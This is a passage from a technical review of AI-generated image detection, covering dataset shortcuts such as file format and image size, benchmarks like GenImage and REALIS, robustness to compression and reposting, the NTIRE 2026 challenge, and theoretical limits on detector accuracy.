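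Four recent detectors scored between 57.2% and 82.5% on the images from GPT Image 2, after scoring between 90.6% and 98.3% on two older benchmarks. Image processing probably contributed to the drop, along with the new generator. To remove differences in size and format, Zhang, Yu and colleagues shrank every image to 320 by 320 pixels and applied JPEG compression and slight blur to imitate online sharing. These steps also destroy fine traces left by generators and make small print hard to read.

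Text was harder for some detectors than for others. GAPL detected 62% of GPT Image 2's natural scenes, 42% of its documents and 80% of its mixed pages. For another detector, LTD, the figures were 84%, 86% and 82%. Each percentage is based on only about 100 to 160 generated images, because half of the images were reserved for training.

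## Why can a high benchmark score mislead?

A detector can score well on a benchmark by relying on a shortcut, such as a difference in file format, size or subject between the real and generated images, rather than on traces left by the generator. The shortcut helps as long as the test images share it with the training images, but on images from other sources it is useless or causes errors.

### File format and size in GenImage

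One of the clearest shortcuts for a detector is file format in GenImage, where the photographs are JPEGs and the generated images are PNGs. PNG compression is lossless, while most of the photographs have a JPEG quality setting of 96. The images also differ in size. The photographs vary but are typically around 450 pixels on each side, while each generator made squares of a single size (128, 256, 512 or 1,024 pixels).

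In *Fake or JPEG?*, Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues tested whether detectors use file format to tell generated images from real ones. They trained a ResNet-50 on each GenImage subset, then saved the generated test images as JPEGs, like the real ones. At quality 95, which barely changes how a picture looks, the detectors labelled most generated images as real. Their average accuracy over all pairs of training and test generators was 53.9%, compared with 66.9% measured by Zhu and colleagues on the original files.

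Compression can also destroy a generator's traces, which might explain this result. The researchers therefore also tested real photographs, which have no such traces to lose. The detector trained on Midjourney images labelled 80.5% of uncompressed portraits as real, rising to 94.8% after JPEG compression at quality 95 and 100% at quality 60. The detector was treating compression itself as evidence that a picture was real.

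Detectors can also use image size as a clue. Every image is resized to 224 by 224 pixels for ResNet-50, so a typical GenImage photograph shrinks by half, while a 256-pixel image from GLIDE hardly shrinks at all. Grommelt and colleagues found that detectors made more mistakes on photographs close in size to the generated images in their training data. The BigGAN detector, for example, mainly misclassified very small photographs.

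The team then removed both differences from the training data. They kept only photographs saved at quality 96 with sides of 450 to 550 pixels, and paired them with 512-pixel generated images compressed to the same quality. Although this cut the training set from about 320,000 images to 75,000, ResNet-50's average accuracy over the eight generators rose from 71.3% to 83.4% with Stable Diffusion 1.4 as the training generator. Accuracy on Wukong fell by about 7 points, probably because the earlier score had benefited from Wukong's images being the same size as Stable Diffusion's.

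Surprisingly, removing a clue present in every subset improved accuracy across subsets. Grommelt and colleagues suggest that the new detectors had to learn traces that survive compression, and that these traces also carry over better to other generators. They also suggest that the old detectors had learned to tell real JPEG traces from the imitations that diffusion models pick up from compressed training pictures, and that these imitations may differ between generators. The researchers did not test either explanation.

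The same difference in compression appeared in all six datasets they surveyed. One was ForenSynths, whose photographs are PNG files but mostly started out as JPEGs. Converting a JPEG to PNG preserves the marks of the earlier compression, so two PNG files can still have different compression histories.

### How the format difference affected DIRE

*DIRE for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection* (2023) introduced a reconstruction test, DIRE, that got nearly perfect results on its original test data. Ricker, Lukovnikov and Fischer examined the published classifiers and data in a supplement to *AEROBLADE* (2024). They found that DIRE's program had saved each difference image in the same format as its source image, so the difference images for photographs were JPEGs and those for generated images were PNGs.

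| Test | Accuracy of the published classifiers |
|---|---|
| Files as published | 99.6% to 100% |
| Differences for generated images resaved as JPEGs | 50.0% to 50.2% |
| Generated images only, half of them labelled "real", all PNGs | 50.0% to 50.3% |
| The same images, with the half labelled "real" resaved as JPEGs | 99.7% to 99.9% |

The last test contained no real images, yet the classifiers separated its two halves almost perfectly because they were detecting JPEG compression. The original results are therefore not evidence for the idea behind DIRE, although classifiers trained on unbiased files might still learn something useful from the differences. *RA-Det* (2026) likewise attributes most of DIRE's high performance to file format and reports that its transfer between generators drops sharply once the formats match.

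*A Difference-in-Difference Approach to Detecting AI-Generated Images* (2026) still uses JPEG photographs and PNG generated images in its main experiments, as DIRE did. In an additional check, a detector trained only on PNG files did well on PNGs and also on JPEGs at two quality settings. This suggests that the detector does not rely on JPEG compression to recognise photographs, provided the PNG photographs had never been JPEGs.

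### Matching format, size and subject

The simplest fix is to save all the images in the same way, but differences in subject can still mislead a detector. In *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection*, Guillaro, Zingarini and colleagues (2024) tested existing detectors on generated images based on two photograph collections. The same detector could score most images from the same generator as "real" when they were based on one collection and as "generated" when they were based on the other. To keep the subjects similar, many dataset builders describe each photograph in words and use the description as the prompt for a generated image.

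The way researchers match the sizes of real and generated images can change which detector scores higher. The photographs they use with Synthbuster are mostly over 4,300 pixels wide, while its generated images are 256 to 2,688 pixels wide. In *Déjà VAE*, Pandey (2026) compared two detectors on this dataset, with thresholds set to flag 5% of real images. One detector's recall was 4.4 percentage points higher than the other's when Pandey shrank the photographs, but 9.7 points lower when Pandey cropped them. Neither method is neutral, because shrinking leaves traces of its own and a crop shows only a small part of the scene.

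Pandey also found a size shortcut in Chameleon, the benchmark of generated images that people mistook for photographs. Every real image in it is 500 pixels wide, but only one of the 11,170 generated images is. A program that called every 500-pixel-wide image real and everything else generated would make one mistake in 26,033 images. Most detectors are not given an image's width, but resizing images to a standard input size leaves traces that depend on their original size. A detector trained on other data could benefit by accident if its training photographs were also about 500 pixels wide, as many of GenImage's are. PE-SMP was trained on GenImage's photographs, so its score of 96.1% on Chameleon may be too high.

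### Training on copies from a latent decoder

Generated images match real photographs more closely when they are made from those photographs. In *Aligned Datasets Improve Detection of Latent Diffusion-Generated Images*, Rajan, Ojha and colleagues (2024) passed 179,257 photographs through the encoder and decoder of a latent diffusion model, without running the diffusion steps. They trained a ResNet-50 to tell the photographs from the copies. Each copy has the same subject, size and proportions as its original, so the main remaining difference is the trace left by the decoder. Images from the full generator should contain the same trace.

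Rajan and colleagues compared this detector with one that Corvi and colleagues had trained on similar photographs and on 256-pixel images generated from text. Many of the photographs were larger than 256 pixels, so preparing the images for training shrank some photographs but only ever enlarged generated images. The older detector came to associate shrinking with real pictures. When Rajan's team shrank Stable Diffusion images by increasing amounts, the older detector's scores dropped sharply after only a little shrinking, while the new detector's scores declined gradually.

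The difference was large on altered images. The team randomly compressed, resized, blurred and recoloured images from Playground, a generator that neither detector had trained on. The older detector caught 24.3% of them and the new one caught 61.3%. A version of the new detector that always trained on a photograph and its copy together, with both cropped identically, caught 76.4%. All three detectors wrongly flagged fewer than 2% of real images.

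In another experiment, the researchers replaced the photographs with 100,000 abstract patterns drawn by short graphics programs. A detector trained on these patterns and their copies caught at least 98% of unaltered images from each of six groups of generators, but it also flagged 15% of real images. Its training included no photographs, so it must have learned mainly how the decoder changes an image.

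This narrow focus is also the method's main weakness. The photograph-trained detectors caught at most 25.9% of images from FLUX.1-dev, whose decoder works from a compressed grid with 16 numbers per position instead of the usual four. Duan (2025) repeated the method with several decoders in *Exploration of Reproducible Generated Image Detection*. A detector trained on copies from Flux's decoder caught 98.3% of Flux images but 0.1% of those from SDXL.

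A small change to a decoder can make a detection test miss most generated images. Pandey passed images through a decoder again and measured how much their DINOv3 features changed. The test caught 94% to 100% of images from four versions of Stable Diffusion at a 5% false positive rate when it used the decoder that had made them, but only 7% to 42% when it used a nearly identical version.

This kind of training can still produce more general detectors. Tianyu Wang and colleagues report that PRL, which was trained on copies made by a single decoder, averaged 93.7% on three benchmarks of images from the internet. PRL uses a much stronger encoder than the ResNet-50 in Rajan and colleagues' experiments, which may help it learn what different decoders have in common.

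Generators that work directly on pixels have no latent decoder to copy from. In *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026), a different type of detector performed worst on two generators of this kind. But it performed well on Imagen 3, whose predecessors also worked on pixels, so the lack of a decoder doesn't fully explain the poor results.

Copying can introduce new shortcuts too. A copy is slightly smoother than its original, so a detector may learn to treat smooth pictures as generated. Pandey countered this by adding blurred photographs, labelled as real, to the training data. Without them, the detectors wrongly flagged 13% to 40% of degraded photographs as generated. Rajan and colleagues found that copies lack the marks left by WebP, another compressed format, so their detector treated those marks as a sign of a real image.

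A copy also lacks anything the diffusion steps would have added. Guillaro and colleagues therefore ran these steps too, using the photograph to guide them so the result showed the same scene. They trained the same network on different kinds of generated image and averaged the results over ten test sets.

| Generated images used for training | AUC | Balanced accuracy at threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
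| Made from a description of the photograph | 0.935 | 61.9% |
| Copied by the latent decoder | 0.946 | 80.7% |
| Made by the diffusion steps, guided by the photograph | 0.947 | 81.4% |
| The same, plus versions with replaced objects or backgrounds | 0.993 | 96.4% |

The diffusion steps alone made little difference. Adding edited versions helped much more, perhaps because they made the training images more varied. When the images were matched more closely than a text description allows, accuracy rose by about 19 points but AUC barely changed, so the main benefit was to move the scores to the correct side of the threshold.

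### REALIS

In *REALIS*, Gushchin, Abud and colleagues (2026) tried to remove several shortcuts from one dataset of 1.43 million images. The generated images come from 42 generators, 33 open and nine commercial, including GPT Image 2 and Nano Banana 2.

The team started with 13 million captioned images from the web. They removed duplicates, small files, collages, watermarked pictures and images that were mostly text, which left 2.9 million. A vision-language model described each one, and a language model turned the description into a prompt of about 35 to 50 words, without adding new details or praise such as "beautiful". Each prompt then went to three or four randomly chosen generators.

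Next, the researchers based limits on size, brightness, complexity and quality on the real images and applied them to both classes. Generated images also had to pass a check for obvious failures. Each real image stayed in the same part of the dataset as all the images generated from its description.

The hard subset, REALIS-Expert, has about 60,000 real and 70,000 generated images. To select the images, the team represented each one by 12 numbers that summarise its subject, the objects in it and its visual quality. They then estimated how densely real and generated images lay around each image, and kept it only if neither class was more than about 1.65 times as dense as the other. They did not use detectors' scores to select images, because that would have tailored the subset to the weaknesses of current detectors.

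This matching lowered the average AUC of existing detectors only slightly, from 0.826 to 0.809. Restricting the subset to the strongest generators lowered it much further, to 0.723, and a stricter quality check brought it to 0.716.

The researchers also made a processed copy of each test set. They used 35 kinds of post-processing at five strengths, including blur, noise, cropping, repeated compression, invisible watermarks and deliberate attacks on image-recognition networks. They applied a random sequence of one to five of these to each image. They then watermarked or shrank many of the images and saved all of them as JPEGs at quality 95.

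The table gives AUC for three detectors with their published weights and after training on REALIS. RINE classifies images using features from several layers of CLIP. Results for the Expert subset cover only its seven open generators.

| Detector | GenImage | WildFake | REALIS validation set | Expert | Expert, processed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RINE, published | 0.973 | 0.874 | 0.536 | 0.547 | 0.443 |
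| RINE, trained on REALIS | 0.882 | 0.795 | 0.975 | 0.851 | 0.634 |
| UnivFD, published | 0.801 | 0.808 | 0.546 | 0.440 | 0.422 |
| UnivFD, trained on REALIS | 0.712 | 0.550 | 0.940 | 0.823 | 0.752 |
| DIRE, published | 0.412 | 0.655 | 0.395 | 0.479 | 0.487 |
| DIRE, trained on REALIS | 0.827 | 0.407 | 0.984 | 0.869 | 0.657 |

RINE's AUC fell from 0.973 on GenImage to 0.443 on the processed Expert images. Post-processing caused only the last part of this fall, since RINE was already close to guessing on unprocessed REALIS images. Its high GenImage score was therefore a poor predictor of its performance on newer generators and different photographs.

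No detector did well on the processed Expert images. The best specialised detector with published weights had an AUC of 0.550, and the best vision-language model, Google's Gemma 4 31B, reached 0.622 without special training. The best detector trained on REALIS was UnivFD, at 0.752. Its design dates from 2023, which suggests that suitable training images matter at least as much as a new design.

On the main test set, detectors trained on REALIS did only slightly better on generators from their training data (average AUC 0.865) than on others (0.853). Some generators were harder to detect than others, with averages on Expert ranging from 0.64 for Kandinsky 5 to 0.86 for a fast version of Stable Diffusion 3.5. Kandinsky 5 was harder to detect than FLUX.1-dev, although they use the same encoder and latent decoder, so a detector may not do equally well on two generators that share a decoder.

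After post-processing, specialised detectors generally missed more generated images and wrongly flagged more real ones. Vision-language models became more inclined to label any image as generated, so they missed fewer generated images but wrongly flagged more real ones.

### High AUC, low recall

REALIS gives an example of the badly placed thresholds that Ren and colleagues found. DMID, a detector trained on REALIS, had an AUC of about 0.92 on images from a version of FLUX.1-dev but flagged only 35% of them at the usual threshold of 0.5. It flagged fewer than 1% of real images, so the threshold was very strict.

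Lowering the threshold would catch more generated images, but an AUC of 0.92 does not show how many photographs would then be wrongly flagged. Suppose the 35% of generated images that the detector flagged all outscored every photograph. For the AUC to be 0.92, the other 65% must outscore about 88% of photographs on average, since 0.35 × 1 + 0.65 × 0.88 is about 0.92. If they all scored at that average level, catching them would mean wrongly flagging about 12% of photographs. AUC covers every threshold, including many that would produce too many false positives to be useful.

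Other detectors had the opposite problem and flagged too many real images. The detectors trained on REALIS had an average false positive rate of 16% at a threshold of 0.5, but Effort flagged 59% of the real images in Expert. It still came second on F1, a common score that combines recall with the share of flagged images that are AI-generated, because F1 doesn't count correctly classified real images.

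Pandey's method uses only real photographs, setting the threshold at the score that 5% of them exceed. This fixes the false positive rate for similar photographs, but the rate may differ for others. Cozzolino and colleagues found that the best threshold for most detectors depended on the collection of real images.

### What REALIS leaves open

REALIS may still contain shortcuts. Gushchin and colleagues matched real and generated images by subject and visual quality, but they warn that this doesn't rule out other differences. Image shape may be one, since Kandinsky 5 produced no images in one common range of landscape proportions. The researchers also don't say whether the unprocessed real and generated files share a format, which matters for DIRE's AUC of 0.984 on the validation set, given that detector's history with file formats.

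Some of the benefit of training on REALIS is specific to REALIS. All three detectors in the table did worse on WildFake after this training, and DIRE was the only one to improve on GenImage. The REALIS training and test images went through the same selection process, so a detector may have learned some of the peculiarities of that process.

The processing was also harsher than what images usually go through when people share them. Nearly half of the steps were at the two highest strengths, and some, such as deliberate attacks, would rarely happen by accident. Because most images went through several steps, the results don't show the effect of each step separately. The results also leave out the nine commercial generators, though before processing their images were about as hard to detect as those from the open generators.

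A few of the published figures look wrong. The detector AIDE has an AUC of 0.081 on GenImage, although its designers reported an accuracy of 86.9% there. A value so far below 0.5 suggests that the detector's scores were reversed, in which case the true figure would be 0.919. ProDet has an AUC of exactly zero on WildFake after a training run that the researchers say failed. Someone should repeat the tests before relying on any single detector's result.

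## How well do detectors handle new generators and altered files?

Detectors that people download and run unchanged miss most images from several current generators. Compression and rephotographing can also defeat detectors that did very well on the original files. Yet in a 2026 competition, the best entries separated real from generated images almost perfectly and still did well after heavy processing. Differences in training data explain most of this gap, though badly chosen thresholds exaggerate it.

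### Published detectors on recent images

Ren and colleagues ran 23 published versions of 16 detectors on samples from 12 datasets, which cover 291 generators. They did not retrain any of the detectors and used a threshold of 0.5 throughout. Average accuracy ranged from 37.5% for CNNDetect to 75.0% for the detector from Park and Owens's Community Forensics project.

A detector's rank on one dataset was a poor guide to its rank on another. The rank correlation between pairs of datasets, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, ranged from 0.01 to 0.87, with a median of 0.52. SAFE, a detector that relies on fine pixel detail, scored 99.8% on GenImage but 9.2% on Synthbuster and 3.2% on Community Forensics' test images. If those test images were half real and half generated, a score of 3.2% would mean that SAFE mislabeled nearly all of both kinds, so they were probably almost all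 generated. If so, some of the averages mix accuracy with recall (the share of generated images detected), and CNNDetect's 37.5% doesn't show that it was worse than guessing.

Training data mattered more than detector design. Three versions of AIDE, identical except for their training images, all scored above 98% on GenImage. On MNW, a collection covering 46 generators, the version trained on GenImage scored 53.5% and the one trained on ProGAN scored 4.7%.

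Recall was lowest on recent generators, most of them commercial. On average, the detectors caught 18% to 24% of images from Firefly v4, Flux Dev and Midjourney v7, 19% from Google's Imagen 4 and 31% from DALL-E 3, compared with 73% from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 87% from ProGAN. Average accuracy fell from about 79% on generators released in 2020 and 2021 to about 38% on those released in 2024. A few detectors were still nearly perfect on many recent generators, while others missed almost everything.

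Since the researchers never adjusted the threshold, part of this fall may come from badly placed thresholds rather than lost evidence. There are other reasons to treat the exact numbers with caution. Four of the researchers, including Ren, work for Scam.ai, a detection company that may benefit from a finding that free detectors are weak. The paper lists UnivFD as a frequency-based detector, although it uses CLIP features, and wrongly describes Chameleon as the output of a single generator. For 14 detectors, it reports almost the same accuracy on AI-GenBench, which spans several years of generators, as on a set made only with Google's Nano Banana. This looks like a copying error. The headline average of 75.0% for the best detector also leaves out two other versions of the Community Forensics detector, which averaged about 88% and about 94% in the paper's full results, the second on 11 datasets.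 The best published detector may therefore be a good deal better than the headline figure suggests.

### When only the threshold is wrong

In *GenSyn10*, Khan, Anwar and Hassan (2026) report a small controlled experiment in which they changed the generator and kept almost everything else the same. They made 60,000 images of ten kinds of subject, such as frogs and trucks, with three generators from late 2025: FLUX.2-dev, HunyuanImage-3.0 and Qwen-Image-2512. They then trained 17 image-recognition networks to tell these images from photographs. The networks were 97.3% to 99.9% accurate on new images from the same three generators. Accuracy fell to between 79.2% and 96.1% on images that Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large made from the same kind of prompts.

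Nearly all of this loss came from the threshold. The photographs were the same in both tests, and no network flagged more than about 1% of them. ConvNeXtV2 had the lowest accuracy and caught only 58.4% of the Stable Diffusion images, but its AUC of 0.9988 was the highest of the 17 networks. With an AUC that high, a threshold that flags 5% of the photographs must catch at least 97% of the generated images. A user could set such a threshold with photographs alone, as Pandey did.

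Most real detection problems are less controlled than this test. The images were only 32 by 32 pixels. The photographs came from CIFAR-10, an older collection whose makers had shrunk them by their own method, while Khan and colleagues shrank all the generated images with a single filter. The networks may have learned to recognise that filter, which would also work on images from the unseen generator and inflate the AUC.

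### New generators after retraining

For AIGIBench, Ziqiang Li and colleagues retrained 11 detectors on 144,000 images, with ProGAN and Stable Diffusion 1.4 as the generators, so their experiments compare detector designs rather than the published versions. Two of the four tests measured how well the detectors recognised images from many sources and coped with damaged images. The other two measured the effects of altering the training images and of cropping test images instead of resizing them.

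SAFE had the highest average accuracy over the 25 subsets, at 79.9%. It detected 63.0% of generated images and wrongly flagged 3.2% of real ones. Its detection rate varied greatly by generator. It was 99.8% for FLUX.1-dev and 97.0% for Imagen 3, but 1.8% for DALL-E 3, which is older than both. A generator's age therefore doesn't reliably predict how hard its images are to detect. Earlier compression of the DALL-E 3 files could also explain the low detection rate, but the experiment doesn't test this.

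Ten of the 11 detectors caught between 7.5% and 39.3% of the AI-generated images from social media, and at most 12.2% of those from art sites. The other detector, UnivFD, caught 55.5% of the AI-generated images from social media but also flagged 46.7% of the real images, so it was barely better than guessing.

Altering the training images didn't help much. Randomly rotating them lowered UnivFD's false positive rate from 26.7% to 13.9%, but also lowered its recall from 71.5% to 54.9%. Cropping test images instead of resizing them raised SAFE's accuracy from 64.9% to 79.9% but lowered UnivFD's by 6 points. SAFE's gain came entirely from mislabeling fewer photographs as AI-generated. Its false positive rate fell from 36.7% to 3.2%, while its recall dropped slightly.

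Newer designs also struggle with newer generators. The four recent detectors that Zhang, Yu and colleagues tested on GPT Image 2 scored between 72.3% and 81.1% on Nano Banana 2. These scores are averages, and some of the results behind them are useless. One of the four, PGC, caught 87% of Nano Banana 2's natural scenes, but its accuracy on that group was 47%, which means it also flagged about 93% of the matching photographs. Some of PGC's other figures are inconsistent. Its overall accuracy on GPT Image 2 is 57.2% in one table, but its results by type of image imply about 69%.

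Training on the new generators helped considerably. Zhang, Yu and colleagues trained their own detector on half of their images, and it scored between 88% and 96% on each type of image in the other half. They don't make clear whether they also retrained the four existing detectors.

### What compression and resizing do to the evidence

JPEG compression describes each block of 8 by 8 pixels as a mixture of 64 wave patterns, then rounds the strength of each pattern to the nearest multiple of that pattern's step size. The steps are generally larger for fine patterns, because people hardly notice changes in them. With the JPEG standard's example table and the usual quality scale, the step for the finest pattern is 10 at quality 95 and 99 at quality 50. If a generator's trace gives that pattern a strength of 20, compression at quality 95 leaves it at 20, but at quality 50 rounds it to zero.

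Shrinking an image mixes neighbouring pixels, which can erase the traces of upsampling. In the enlarged row 4, 4, 2, 2, 0, 0, 2, 2, upsampling has left pairs of equal values. Averaging each pair halves the row to 4, 2, 0, 2 and removes this trace. Traces with wider spacing can survive but shift to different frequencies. A pattern that repeats every eight pixels repeats every four at half size, so a detector trained on full-size images may miss it.

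The AIGIBench results after compression at quality 50 show both lost evidence and misplaced thresholds. Guessing would give an average precision of 0.5.

| Detector | Recall, before and after | False positive rate, before and after | Average precision, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnivFD | 71.5%, 33.0% | 26.7%, 8.9% | 0.756, 0.716 |
| CNNDetect | 11.6%, 17.2% | 1.8%, 5.7% | 0.670, 0.637 |
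| NPR | 41.9%, 0.2% | 6.2%, 0.0% | 0.739, 0.592 |
| AIDE | 67.0%, 1.5% | 11.9%, 1.1% | 0.827, 0.503 |
| SAFE | 63.0%, 0.0% | 3.2%, 0.0% | 0.826, 0.487 |

After compression, UnivFD lost more than half of its recall but still ranked generated images above real ones almost as well as before. Compression lowered the scores of both real and generated images, so a lower threshold would recover much of the lost recall. SAFE and AIDE became no better than guessing at any threshold. CNNDetect was already weak but barely got worse, probably because it was trained on compressed images as well.

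Faint random noise did similar damage, cutting SAFE's recall to 1.2%. Shrinking the images to half size and enlarging them again harmed most detectors less. However, the researchers shrank the images by keeping some pixels and dropping the rest, without the averaging that ordinary resizing usually involves.

### Reposting and rephotographing

Most images that people want to check have been through several such steps. Platforms typically resize and recompress uploads, each with its own settings, so every repost can remove a little more of the generator's traces. Rephotographing a print or a screen replaces every pixel. The lens blurs the picture, the sensor adds its own noise, and the camera fills in missing colours. The new file is a photograph, so it has the camera traces that some detectors use to recognise real images.

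*Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured these effects with RRDataset, a set of 10,000 real and 10,000 generated images. Most show subjects such as wars, disasters and political events, with the real ones taken from news agencies and similar sources. The team put every image through two to six rounds of sharing on eight platforms, including WhatsApp, Facebook and X. They also made re-digitised versions by scanning printed images or photographing images that were printed, shown on a screen or projected.

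The RRDataset study tested 17 detectors and 10 vision-language models. It trained 16 of the detectors on GenImage images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and then on part of RRDataset, which gave them an advantage that a downloaded detector lacks. The vision-language models had no special training. DRCT had the best overall accuracy, at 89.6%. It learns from images that a diffusion model has redrawn.

| Detector | Recall: original | Reposted | Re-digitised | False positive rate: original | Reposted | Re-digitised |
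|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRCT | 93.5% | 92.8% | 64.3% | 4.5% | 4.9% | 3.8% |
| DIRE | 89.7% | 90.3% | 1.4% | 1.8% | 2.1% | 1.1% |
| AIDE | 79.0% | 74.7% | 76.0% | 21.1% | 21.3% | 16.9% |
| UnivFD | 64.8% | 44.6% | 36.2% | 35.1% | 29.2% | 24.3% |
| SAFE | 98.3% | 0.9% | 2.3% | 11.8% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| GPT-4o | 96.3% | 79.4% | 69.2% | 7.3% | 10.0% | 23.1% |

Of the 17 detectors, SAFE was the best at catching AI-generated images in their original files and the worst at catching them after reposting, when it labelled almost every image as real. A checker who knew only its results on original files would trust that label.

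DIRE worked on reposted images but not on rephotographed ones. Reposting should have removed the difference in file format that produced DIRE's early results, so the detector must have relied on something else here. It is unclear whether this was a trace of the generation process or another quirk of the dataset, because the fine-tuning images came from the same collection as the test images.

AIDE's stability seems to contradict AIGIBench, where compression reduced the same design's accuracy to chance. Chunxiao Li and colleagues attribute the stability to AIDE's CLIP features, which depend more on a picture's content than on fine pixel detail. The different training images are a more likely explanation, because AIDE had the same features in AIGIBench, so it is risky to call any design robust based on one experiment. A newer detector, *SPECTRA-Net* (2026), lost a larger share of its recall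 on RRDataset than AIDE did, catching 76.7% of the original generated images and 45.4% of the re-digitised ones.

People also did worse on altered images. The same team had 192 participants judge original, reposted and re-digitised pictures. For wars, disasters and similar subjects, participants identified 46% of the generated images in their original form but only 23% after reposting. After seeing a few more examples, they identified 42% of the reposted ones. This improvement led the researchers to give vision-language models instructions about the effects of sharing and rephotographing. GPT-4o's accuracy on re-digitised images rose from 73.1% to 78.6%, so some of its earlier errors came from treating image damage as evidence about an image's origin.

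### The NTIRE 2026 challenge

A 2026 competition had much better results than REALIS, which some of the same organisers built and where the best detector reached an AUC of only 0.752 on processed images. *NTIRE 2026 Challenge on Robust AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (Gushchin, Abud and colleagues, 2026) describes the competition's dataset of 108,750 real images and 185,750 images from 42 generators. The organisers processed half of the test images with one to five successive steps of 36 possible kinds, including blur, cropping, repeated compression and attacks meant to erase watermarks. 511 people registered, and 20 teams submitted valid final entries.

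The winning team, MICV from Ant Group, had an average AUC of 0.9974 on unprocessed images and 0.9723 on processed ones. Ant International scored almost the same, at 0.9972 and 0.9721, and the third team scored 0.9786 and 0.9251. Each of the two test sets had only about 1,250 processed images, so the difference between the top two teams is too small to be meaningful, but the gap to third place is substantial.

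The teams' scores differed much more on processed images than on images from new generators. Shallow Real had an AUC of 0.9953 on unprocessed images, close to the winner's, but 0.8336 on processed ones, which put it ninth.

MICV's entry combines six DINOv3 encoders, split into a group of four and a group of two. Each group produces a probability that the image is generated, and the final score is the average of the two. MICV trained all six encoders in full on millions of images. These came from existing datasets such as GenImage, WildFake, AIGIBench and Community Forensics, from the organisers, and from recent open and commercial generators that the team ran itself. The team randomly damaged the training images, starting with single alterations such as blur and building up to long combinations.

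MICV used focal loss to concentrate training on difficult images. Focal loss multiplies each image's ordinary cross-entropy loss by (1 − *p*)², where *p* is the probability the detector gives to the correct answer. This cuts the loss from 0.11 to about 0.001 for an easy image with *p* = 0.9, but only from 2.30 to about 1.87 for a difficult one with *p* = 0.1, so easy images have almost no influence on training. MICV also halved every term, which doesn't change the balance between easy and difficult images.

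Training took about eight hours on 32 A100 chips, which a company or a well-funded laboratory can easily afford. Running such a detector on every upload is harder. Ant International's entry uses two encoders with 7 billion parameters each and processes 2.21 images per second on one A100. At that speed, one chip would need more than five days to process a million images. Reagvis Labs' entry is much lighter and needs less than 4 GB of memory, but its AUC on processed images was 0.860.

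### Why the challenge entries did so much better

The challenge entries were trained on far more relevant images than the detectors Ren and colleagues downloaded. The organisers' training set left out the commercial generators used in the tests, but teams could add other data. MICV trained on images from Nano Banana Pro, which was also in one of the two test sets, and from the GPT-Image and Seedream families. The tests included newer or related members of those two families. Both leading teams also used Z-Image, a close relative of a generator in both test sets. Gushchin and colleagues don't report results by generator, so their results don't show how much worse the entries did on generators that were completely new to them.

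The teams also knew roughly what kinds of processing to expect. The organisers supplied a program for 12 kinds and added others in later stages. The third-placed team, TeleAI-TeleGuard, added three more to its training because they resembled what it saw in the validation images. An operator that can collect examples of the images it receives could do the same, but someone checking a single picture from an unknown source can't.

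The measures also differ. The challenge used AUC, which does not penalise a badly placed threshold, whereas Ren and colleagues used a measure that does. Even an AUC of 0.9723 can leave many generated images undetected. If the scores of real and generated images followed bell curves of equal width, a detector with that AUC would catch about 65% of processed generated images at a false positive rate of 1%, and the winner's AUC on unprocessed images would correspond to about 95%. The actual score distributions may differ, but the calculation gives an idea of how much room for error remains when most of the images are real.

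Retraining on current generators and damaged images can therefore restore much of the performance older detectors have lost, at least if the operator keeps retraining. The challenge does not show that this works for rephotographed pictures, because all 36 kinds of processing were done in software, without a printer, a scanner or a camera pointed at a screen.

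## Can detection keep pace with generation?

Retraining can bring a detector up to date, but developers may have to repeat it for every new generator. Some researchers argue that detection must eventually fail, because a perfect generator would leave nothing to detect. So far, regular retraining has kept detectors fairly accurate on average. They do worse when a new generator differs a lot from earlier ones, and worse still when someone deliberately hides an image's origin.

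### The limit on any detector

The argument that detection must fail relies on the total variation distance (TV) between real and generated images. Let *p*(*x*) be the probability that a randomly chosen real image is exactly the image *x*, and *q*(*x*) the same probability for a generated image. Then

TV = ½ ∑ |*p*(*x*) − *q*(*x*)|

where the sum runs over every possible image. TV is 0 if both sources produce each image equally often, and 1 if no image could come from both.

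Suppose 30% of a generator's images are of a kind that never occurs among real ones, and 30% of real images are of a kind the generator never makes. The other 70% of each could equally well have come from either source, so TV is 0.3. The best possible detector gets the distinctive 30% right and can only guess about the rest. With equal numbers of real and generated images, its accuracy is 30% plus half of 70%, or 65%.

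The same reasoning works for any two sources. The best possible detector picks, for each image, the source more likely to produce it. *Rethinking Visual Provenance* (2026) shows that when each source supplies half the images, this strategy has an error rate of (1 − TV)/2, where TV is the total variation distance between the sources' image distributions. No detector's accuracy can therefore exceed (1 + TV)/2.

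AUC has a ceiling too. TV is also the largest possible difference between the two sources' chances of producing an image from any given set. The images that a detector flags form such a set, so its recall can't exceed its false positive rate by more than TV. From this, Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, derived the limit

AUC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2

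| TV | Highest possible accuracy | Highest possible AUC | Highest possible recall at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.5 | 1% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0.755 | 31% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 0.875 | 51% |
| 0.9 | 95% | 0.995 | 91% |

Detection is hardest when the false positive rate must be low. Even at a total variation distance of 0.9, a detector that flags only 1% of real images must miss at least 9% of generated ones.

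Post-processing can lower these ceilings but not raise them. If a detector did better on compressed copies than any detector could on the originals, compressing each original before running that detector would beat the best possible result on originals, which is a contradiction. The argument assumes that real and generated images go through the same processing. If only one class does, the processing itself becomes a clue, as file format did in GenImage.

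### What the limit means for images

Sadasivan and colleagues wrote about text, but their formula holds for any two sources. They call the trade-off unsurprising, and it follows from a standard result in statistics. Their more controversial claim is that TV shrinks as generators improve, so detection keeps getting harder. To test this, they trained small language models on artificial three-word sequences, for which they could calculate TV exactly. They also estimated TV for four sizes of the language model GPT-2, after sorting its vocabulary into five groups. In both cases, larger models had a smaller TV. These results don't show that TV has also shrunk for images, and the researchers say that estimating the true TV from samples is extremely hard.

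*The Unwinnable Arms Race of AI Image Detection* (2025) describes the extreme case for images, the perfect generator in Goodfellow and colleagues' proof. Against such a generator, a detector can do no better than always choosing the more common class. But as long as the distributions of real and generated images differ at all, some detector can beat guessing.

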